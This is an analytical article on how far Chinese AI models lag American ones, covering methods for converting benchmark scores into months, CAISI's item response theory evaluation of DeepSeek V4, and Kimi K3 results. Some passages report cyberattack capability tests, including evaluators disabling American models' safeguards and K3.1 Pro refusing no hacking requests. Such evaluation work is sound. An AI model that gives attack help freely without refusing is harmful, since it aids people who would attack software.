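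An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Executives who want to buy chips also have an interest in saying so, and a shortage is a convenient excuse for a disappointing model. But Anthropic wants the controls tightened and these executives want them lifted, so their agreement that chips are very important is better evidence than either statement alone. It establishes that chips matter a great deal, but not that they are the only thing that matters.

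### The case that China is running a different race

Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubts that the frontier is the right measure of China's AI sector. He told Congress that Beijing's goal is to spread AI through the economy rather than to build AGI. If he is right, the lag partly reflects Beijing's priorities. National plans since 2017, including the recent "AI Plus" initiative, treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that can improve many kinds of work.

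Chan describes several other things that Chinese developers and officials are trying to achieve.

- Efficiency. Chinese laboratories favour models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. They also store parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory and computing time at some cost in accuracy. Moonshot designed its K2 Thinking model to run this way.
- Adoption. Open weights let developers anywhere adapt a Chinese model and run it on their own machines, and Chinese cloud companies are expanding in emerging markets.
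- Machines that act in the physical world. The Chinese company Unitree announced that it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robotics is also a main target of a new $138 billion state fund for venture capital.

China has advantages here. It added over 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, while American companies increasingly worry about finding electricity for their data centres. It already makes many of the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need. Chan doesn't think these advantages are decisive, since he thinks Google's Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving cars and American companies have the best AI models for robots. But he expects the American companies to find large-scale manufacturing harder.

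*How China Caught Up on AI* (Campbell, 2026) similarly contrasts America's pursuit of breakthroughs with China's bet on scale, speed and everyday use. Whether that bet makes sense depends on how much a country loses by being a few months late. Asia Society argues that the loss is modest, because no country can win at AI for good and competitors will copy whatever the leader builds. It cites the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years.

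A hospital that uses AI to read scans loses little if its model is eight months old. A lag like that can do much more harm in a conflict. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing would have been first to have a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Even a short period of sole access could be valuable. Anthropic nevertheless accepts part of the adoption argument. It ranks model intelligence as the most important front in the two countries' competition, but thinks China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster.

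### How much of the lag China chose

The weakest part of the argument is that a choice is hard to tell from a lack of alternatives. Chan acknowledges that limited compute and capital shaped China's priorities alongside government policy, and that its laboratories pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) gives the same two causes. If constraints pushed developers towards cheap, practical models, then the different race is largely a result of the chip shortage, not a separate explanation of the lag.

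Officials and companies may also want different things. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. Moonshot made K3 larger than any recent flagship from its domestic rivals, which suggests that it is interested in the frontier. An expert on Chinese AI quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) called K3 an "ambitious, even risky attempt" to escape the reputation of Chinese models as a cheap alternative. Chan compares Beijing's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. That drive is harder to interpret, because a country needs chips both to train frontier models and to run ordinary ones everywhere.

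Chan's account resembles Gwern's 2024 thread, except that Gwern thought China's leaders were not very interested in AI, while Chan thinks they want it badly but for other purposes. In either case, Beijing could change its priorities. One speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion of K3 had no doubt that the government could change course if it encountered a much more frightening model than today's. The current preference has shaped policy since 2017, which is long enough for it to look structural, but leaders could drop it far more quickly than they could build a chip industry.

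### What each view predicts

The views lead to different predictions about what would happen if conditions changed. Proponents made some of these predictions themselves. Gwern expected China to keep trailing if the controls ended, while Anthropic believes that China could have matched or passed the United States without them. Fedasiuk expects that ending the distillation of American models would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. The other predictions follow from the reasoning behind each view.

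The structural view and the chip view differ most on what growing demand would do. If Chinese companies lag because customers won't pay, richer customers should help them catch up. If they lag only because they can't get chips, more customers would make matters worse, since chips used to serve customers can't be used for training. Moonshot had to turn subscribers away in July for this reason. But higher revenue would also let companies rent more chips abroad, so the chip view's prediction holds only while the supply is fixed.

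A large new supply of chips would not by itself show whether the structural view or the different-race view is right, because the lag would persist under both. If the structural view is right, cautious companies would order few chips or use them to repeat proven work, whereas companies in a different race would order many and use them to run AI in factories, offices and robots.

| View | If chips become plentiful | If American companies block distillation | If Chinese demand for AI grows |
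|---|---|---|---|
| The lag is structural | The lag shrinks only a little, because caution and weak demand remain | The lag grows, though developers can still copy published ideas | The lag shrinks, but slowly if founders and investors stay cautious |
| China has caught up | Chinese models sometimes take the lead | Progress slows, but Chinese models stay fairly close | Chinese companies earn more, with little change in the rankings |
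| Only chips are missing | The lag disappears, and China may move ahead | The lag grows, reaching one to two years if smuggling and offshore computing also stop | The lag grows while chip supply is fixed, because users take capacity away from training |
| China is running a different race | The lag changes little, because most new chips run AI across the economy | The lag grows, but adoption continues with existing models | The lag stays or grows, as companies concentrate on cheap and specialised models |

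## How a lag in months is calculated

Most of these predictions are about whether the lag will grow or shrink, so testing them requires a consistent way to measure it. Evaluators estimate the lag indirectly, by scoring models on benchmarks and finding out when the leader first reached the follower's current score.

Suppose a leader releases models that score 100 points in January, 110 in May and 120 in September, and a follower releases one in September that scores 108. The leader passed 108 between January and May, so the follower's lag is between four and eight months. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach 120, which depends on how fast it improves. At two points a month, it will need six months. The leader will probably have a better model by then, so the follower would still be behind.

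When both sides improve steadily, the lag is the difference in scores divided by the leader's monthly gain, and the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's monthly gain. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. In the example, the leader gains 2.5 points a month, so the lag is 12 ÷ 2.5 = 4.8 months. Published estimates are usually lags, because scaling01 and others consider the forward-looking gap a forecast that depends on assumptions about future compute and talent.

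### Uneven release dates

Models come out at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores, so evaluators have to decide which date to count from. In the example, counting from the nearest higher-scoring model, released in May, gives a lag of four months. That is too short, because the follower hasn't matched that model yet. Counting from the nearest lower-scoring model, released in January, gives eight months, which is too long because the follower has already passed it.

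The third method is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure how many months apart the lines are. This uses more of the data and shows whether the lag is changing, but a new model that breaks the trend has little effect on the result. The result also depends on the shape of the line. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a single straight line through the years before and after would fit neither period well. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 months using the nearest model above, 5.3 using the nearest below and 6.1 using trend lines.

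Epoch AI calculates its seven-month average for China by repeating a version of the first method for every day since 2023. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag therefore grows by a day each day until a Chinese developer releases a stronger model. If the follower in the example released nothing more until December, its lag would rise from four months to seven. The average lag over all these days is usually longer than the lag measured on the day of a big Chinese release.

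The lag also depends on the rule for deciding when two models match. Epoch AI refits its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores to estimate the uncertainty in each model's score. It calculated its four-month figure for open-weight models by counting a model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the figure to six months. The average difference over the same period was eight points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about seven months.

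### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4

CAISI estimated the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro with item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that puts students' abilities and the difficulty of questions on one scale. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. CAISI used the simplest version, in which the only thing that distinguishes one task from another is its difficulty:

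probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI recorded which tasks each model solved, then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. This method can compare models that took different tests.

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of them, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, were held out, meaning their tasks are not public, so developers can't easily train on them.

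| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
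| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | Estimated ability | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

The estimated abilities have margins of error of 27 or 28 points. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. The true multiple is slightly higher because 3 is a rounded figure. CAISI's later reports describe the same kind of scale as a tenfold increase in odds per 400 points, which gives a multiple of about 14.

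If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, multiplying its odds by 12.5 gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 58% of the time. On an easier task that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99%, so the same difference in ability would add only nine percentage points.

To turn these scores into months, CAISI matched V4 with an American model that performed about as well, GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 came out on 23 April 2026, and CAISI reported a lag of "about 8 months". Trend lines through each country's best models gave roughly the same lag.

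The two-month lag on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose comes from the same kind of matching. On those benchmarks, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out 11 and seven weeks earlier. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, put the model further behind the frontier, at three to six months.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, objected that CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 produced most of V4's deficit. CAISI's scores support this objection. V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six benchmarks and was at most five percentage points behind on the remaining two, yet its estimated ability was 199 points lower. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their domain, so together they carry 40% of the weight. PortBench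 carries another 10%.

They also had doubts about each of the three benchmarks. CAISI ran only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks on V4 and estimated the rest of the score. It scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, but it did so for every model, so this shouldn't favour either country. PortBench is private, so nobody outside CAISI can check it, but developers can't train on it either. V4's PortBench result doesn't look like a fluke, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later scored 42% on the same test, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

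Another complaint is that CAISI ran the models in a simple agent program with a fixed budget of tokens. Developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code, and Brand and Lambert think a fair comparison would let each model use the program that suits it. They cite the port of Bun, a widely used programming tool, to another programming language as evidence that models can do more than such benchmarks suggest. This shows that simple set-ups understate what models can do, but not that they understate Chinese models more than American ones. Lambert thinks the true gap is larger than Brand thinks it is.

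The choice of domains is harder to judge, because no list is obviously right. CAISI's list omits images, law and accounting, and gives hacking a fifth of the weight. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks for K3, 24 test vision or agents and none tests hacking, by scaling01's count. Even within hacking, the lag varies by task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that AISI found GLM-5.2 performed most like a model 4.3 months older on short tasks, but most like one almost seven months older on a long simulated attack.

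The trend lines are based on few models. tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* lists only eight Chinese models on CAISI's line, from R1 to V4. Because V4 is the last, an error in its score would noticeably change the slope. Brand and Lambert saw a widening gap in CAISI's chart, while tomwong001 saw two lines rising at about the same rate. The statistical method, item response theory, has a similar problem. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues' *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) points out that its standard tools were made for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers (35 models in CAISI's chart) and far more questions.

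Because CAISI fixed its test suite in advance, it couldn't drop tests on which V4 did well. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the low scores. But a suite fixed in advance may still be unrepresentative, and the suite changes over time. The July report on GLM-5.2 has no ARC-AGI-2 score and adds ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software. Any difference in lag between the V4 and GLM-5.2 reports could therefore come partly from the change of tests.

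CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. In September 2025, it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying the report was clear "that American AI dominates". His enthusiasm is a good reason to want outsiders to check PortBench, though it doesn't make the scores wrong. Eight months is a credible estimate of the lag in the abilities that CAISI tested. It is a weaker estimate of the lag across everything a model can do, because three tests carry half of the weight.

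### Why percentage gaps mislead

The best-known figure suggesting that the gap has nearly closed is 2.7%, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It compares scores on Arena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the ByteDance model's score.

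That percentage has no useful meaning, because zero on the Arena scale is arbitrary. Tunguz explains that every model starts at 1,000 points, then gains points when it wins and loses them when it doesn't. If models started at zero instead, the same votes would give the two models 503 and 464 points, a gap of 8.4%. If they started at 2,000, the gap would be 1.6%.

The difference in points predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual chess-style scale, a model that leads by 39 points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56% of the time. The lead used to be much larger. Fortune reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, which implies that GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of votes between the two. So Stanford was right that Chinese models had become nearly as popular with Arena's users.

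A small difference in votes can coexist with a long lag, because most users don't ask a chatbot to break into a network or rewrite a large program, and many couldn't judge the result. The lag also can't be calculated from the percentage without knowing when an American model first reached 1,464 points. The Next Web compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023, but those are differences in the share of questions answered correctly, so the comparison can't show how much the gap has shrunk. Such figures are still popular. China Daily, for example, put the gap at "around 3 percent" in October 2026.

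The percentage of correct answers has a true zero, but it can also mislead. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 scored only six percentage points lower than GPT-5.5 but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

### Saturated, leaked and familiar tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. The three mathematics contests in CAISI's suite had reached that point. OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so V4's three-point deficit to GPT-5.5 is about one problem. In the July report, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on SMT 2025 by 98% to 95%, although Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 only 21%. Older tests show the same pattern. In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, seven models scored between 86% and 90% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro but between 17% and 74% on the hacking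 test Cybench.

Small choices in testing can change scores by more than such narrow differences. For the mathematics contests in the July report, CAISI used an answer format that Z.ai recommended, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces the problem by estimating, for each benchmark, the ability a model needs to score 50% and how sharply scores rise with ability. A one-point lead on a nearly solved test then counts for less than a large lead on a hard one. Artificial Analysis sets the weights of its tests by hand, and scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On that index, K3's lag by the nearest-model methods is 1.2 to 1.6 months, about a third of its lag by the same methods on the ECI.

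Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Held-out tests guard against this. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination is only one possible reason for the discrepancy, since PortBench also tests a different kind of programming from most public benchmarks.

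Developers can also tune a model to a familiar type of test without seeing the questions, by using reinforcement learning on practice tasks that resemble a public benchmark. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks Chinese laboratories can keep up on any test they can imitate in this way, and that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies. Open-weight models are far behind on a few unusual tests, including ARC-AGI-2. But Lambert considers it naive to attribute their success to tuning alone, because they do unexpectedly well on many other obscure tests. Distillation may also raise scores on familiar tests, and scaling01 suggests this as one reason for K3's high rank.

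American companies overstate their models' scores about as much as Chinese companies do. SPAR (2026) compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent results for the same models and benchmarks. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies are unusually dishonest about their scores. It can't rule out that they tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks, because such tuning also raises scores in independent tests.

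### Unequal tokens and model size

Two models can get the same score using very different amounts of compute, because one reasons for longer or has more parameters. CAISI limits this difference by giving every model the same token budget on its agent tests, which is up to a million weighted tokens for each PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond task. Moonshot's published results for K3 had no common limit.

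Model size is harder to adjust for because American companies rarely disclose it, but scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. If so, Moonshot needed a model almost twice as large to compete with it. This is one reason scaling01 thinks lags based on scores alone make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

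The Chinese model V4 looks better when cost is taken into account. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model with an estimated ability of 749, on the cost of tasks that both could solve. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

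## What the measurements show from 2023 to late 2026

Published estimates of the Chinese lag since 2023 range from about five weeks to 14 months, largely because evaluators have compared different models on different abilities. Epoch AI measures general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones on the same scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability and published results in July 2026 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and December 2026 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*).

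Three other figures come from press reports. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) covers one by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) covers the successor to Kimi K3 that Moonshot released in October.

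| Date | Source | Comparison | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Daily comparison on the ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| January to September 2025 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Match with older closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | ECI | 3 months |
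| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 and the frontier | Developer's own estimate | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro and American models, five domains | Item response theory | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | ECI | 4 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Chinese and American models | Percentage difference in performance | 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year |
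| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | Match with older closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, general ability | Preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, mostly agent and coding tasks | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier | Benchmark comparison | 4 months |
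| October 2026 | EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro and an American closed model | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index | About 3 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking | Match with an older closed model | About 4 months |

Several rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, but some strong Chinese models are closed, so China's lag could be somewhat shorter than those rows show.

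Comparing one organisation's figures over time is a safer way to see a trend than comparing figures from different organisations, but the trends differ between organisations. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose by a month. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence shrank from 9% to 6% in one month, after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, but a percentage gap can't be converted into months.

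AISI's July range for the lag is based on GLM-5.2, with one end taken from short tasks and the other from a long simulated attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like a closed model five months older on the 70 short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American hacking model of its time. V4 Pro's lag on long attacks therefore exceeded AISI's range.

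AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. V4 Pro cost about $1.19 per attempt, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money. Repeated attempts help little, however, if the model lacks a necessary skill.

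The lag has also varied widely around Epoch AI's average. Alibaba's best Qwen3 model scored 145.3 on the ECI in July 2025. Over the next five months, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released another leading model, but none scored meaningfully higher. Meanwhile, the best American score rose from 147 to 154. At the end of December, the Chinese models were still at a level that OpenAI's o3 had first exceeded more than eight months earlier.

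### How Kimi K3 performed

Kimi K3 ended that stagnation by July 2026, but its results varied widely by task. It did best at building web pages. Arena scores collected by Counterpoint Research put it 48 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in front-end coding, which implies users would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and cost 40% less, according to Axios.

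K3 also did well at office work. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a private test called AA-Briefcase, in which models work through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs. K3 came second to Fable 5. Moonshot could not have trained on these tasks, so the result is good evidence that K3's ability extends beyond public tests. But K3 averaged nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

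scaling01 found K3 level with Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill speeds up AI research itself. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Hacking was Kimi K3's weakest area. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack on browser software, beginning with making the program crash. K3 earned credit only at the earlier stages.

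UK AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally block many hacking requests. The comparison therefore measures the models' underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

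The security company Irregular obtained a more favourable result. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, its test of long attacks. Closed models began solving some of the tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so in July, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. That suggests K3 reached this threshold about four to six months after the closed models. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly more reliable on its hardest tests.

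| Ability | Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding | Arena votes | 1,679 points | Fable 5: 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,618 |
| Office work | AA-Briefcase | 1,543 points | Fable 5: 1,574; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,501; Opus 4.8: 1,347 |
| Mixed tasks, mainly agents and coding | Artificial Analysis index, July version | 57 points, third place | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher |
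| General ability | ECI | 155.5 points (preliminary) | Fable 5: 160 |
| Hard mathematics | FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro was seven months older |
| Attacking browser software | ExploitBench | 32.2% | Leading models: 76.2% on average |
| Attacking a simulated network | The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 on average | Leading models: step 28.5 on average |

### Why one model can be six weeks or five months behind

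In scaling01's comparison, K3 scored between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index. Those models were released 37 and 49 days before K3, respectively. On the ECI, K3 scored between GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February. American companies released several strong models between February and June, so a modest difference in K3's estimated ability can add three or four months to its lag.

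The indexes give different results for that ability because they emphasise different tasks. The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to agent tasks and short programming tasks, and K3 is good at both. The ECI depends more on harder tests, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can score low on it despite excelling in its own field.

scaling01's calculations show how much this matters. Before any of Epoch AI's test results were available, scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI of 158.3. With Epoch AI's first results, including the poor one on FrontierMath, the estimate fell to 155.5.

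Even that figure is rough. scaling01 gives it a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. The lower end is about the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and the upper end is about that of GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so K3 could have been three to eight months behind. Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published a final score for K3.

Neither index shows why K3's hacking results were weak. The Decoder suggests Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, which would have taught it little about attacking software. Moonshot may also have given hacking less attention, since it published no hacking results for K3.

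### After the autumn releases

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google followed in October with the first of its Gemini 4 models. Chinese companies released only smaller, faster "Flash" models from late July until late October, according to the Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. By then, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index.

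Moonshot's K3.1 Pro cut the gap to three points when it came out on 23 October. It scored 55 and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, while Opus 5.5 led with 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it and Opus 5.5 again scored 58, so the gap was back to 12 points even though the models hadn't changed.

Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new version, up from 45%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It also includes new tests of scientific research and real software projects. Chinese models may have lost ground because developers had tuned them to public tests, or because the new tasks require abilities they lack. K3's second place on the wholly private AA-Briefcase suggests that tuning to public tests is not the whole explanation.

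An earlier revision had already lowered K3's score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond, which had become saturated, and added harder tests. K3 had scored 57 in July, but it scored 44 on the index in use in October, according to *Aufholjagd* (Schock, 2026). K3 itself had not got worse. Because the tests had changed, its July score is not comparable with a December score.

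Keeping the same tests for years would not solve the problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is "a product of a particular era". Newer models all score near the maximum on old tests, while new tests are too hard to show differences between models from a few years ago.

Scores since 27 October are comparable because they all use the new version. On 8 December, Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47, the same as K3.1 Pro, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in six weeks because the best American score had risen by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places.

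Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42, below GPT-6.2 Sol's 57, and cost about five times as much per task ($5.08 compared with $1.01).

The lag looks less dramatic when measured in months. EconoTimes reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which tracks ability over time on one continuous scale. If MiniMax-M4 is no better than K3.1 Pro, the lag had grown to about four and a half months by 8 December.

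The American rate of progress gives a similar figure. The top score rose seven points in roughly two months, from Opus 5.5 in September to Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, an 18-point gap is about five months. If the leader is speeding up, a follower can therefore fall further behind in points while staying a similar number of months behind.

AISI also concluded in December that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held" since July. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI had built.

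Moonshot's result is impressive because American models had improved so much in the meantime. In July, AISI had warned that it could not predict from its findings whether open-weight models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring. By October, one open-weight model had reached Mythos 5's level on the new networks.

K3.1 Pro also did not refuse any of AISI's hacking requests, although China Daily had reported that Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

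### Narrowing, steady or widening

China's lag in general ability has fluctuated without a clear trend since 2023. K3's lag of four to five months was near the short end of Epoch AI's range, as expected for a major model in its first week. Mowshowitz points out that K3's unofficial ECI falls exactly on the earlier Chinese trend. From July 2025 to July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about ten points and the best American score by about 13. Given the uncertainty in K3's score, that difference is too small to show that the gap in ability was widening.

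The best evidence of a lasting improvement is in hacking. The lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, and the December result suggests that it has stayed there. CAISI's tests of Moonshot's K2 Thinking showed the earlier weakness. The model nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro but scored only 40% on Cybench, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%.

Chinese models have at times caught up in some kinds of coding. K3 led in front-end work in July. In October, K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Larger software projects were much harder for them. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainers of a real program would accept a model's changes. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 46% of the tasks, compared with 28% for the best open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

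The differences were wider still in science and specialised knowledge. K3.1 Pro scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult expert questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. These results show that China's success in coding had not extended equally to other subjects, but they can't show whether the gap had been growing, because the tests were new in October.

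The near-parity Chinese models reached on the Artificial Analysis index in summer didn't last, though part of the reversal came from harder tests. By December the gap in points was growing again with the index unchanged, but Chinese models probably still lagged by no more than the seven-month average. Six weeks is too short to establish a new trend, especially when American companies had just released several flagship models.

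### Unreleased models

The tests that placed K3 near the top excluded Anthropic's Mythos, as RANE (2026) noted when K3 appeared. Anthropic's staff had used a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release on 7 April.

On the ECI, counting Mythos from February raises K3's lag only from 4.4 months to 4.7, because K3 was already well behind publicly available models. The first public American model to outscore K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, in early March. Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at 161 points, was in use about nine days earlier.

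An unreleased model matters more to estimates of the lag once a follower comes close to its level. About four months after Mythos 5 came out, K3.1 Pro equalled it at hacking. If Mythos Preview could already have done as well on AISI's new networks, the lag would be six and a half months from the preview's limited release, or eight months from the day Anthropic's staff began using it.

The projected gap is also longer when measured from a model's first internal use rather than its release. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score around 7 March 2027, which is 11 months after the model's limited release but more than 12 months after its first known use inside Anthropic. The projection assumes that Chinese progress stays linear, and its confidence interval runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

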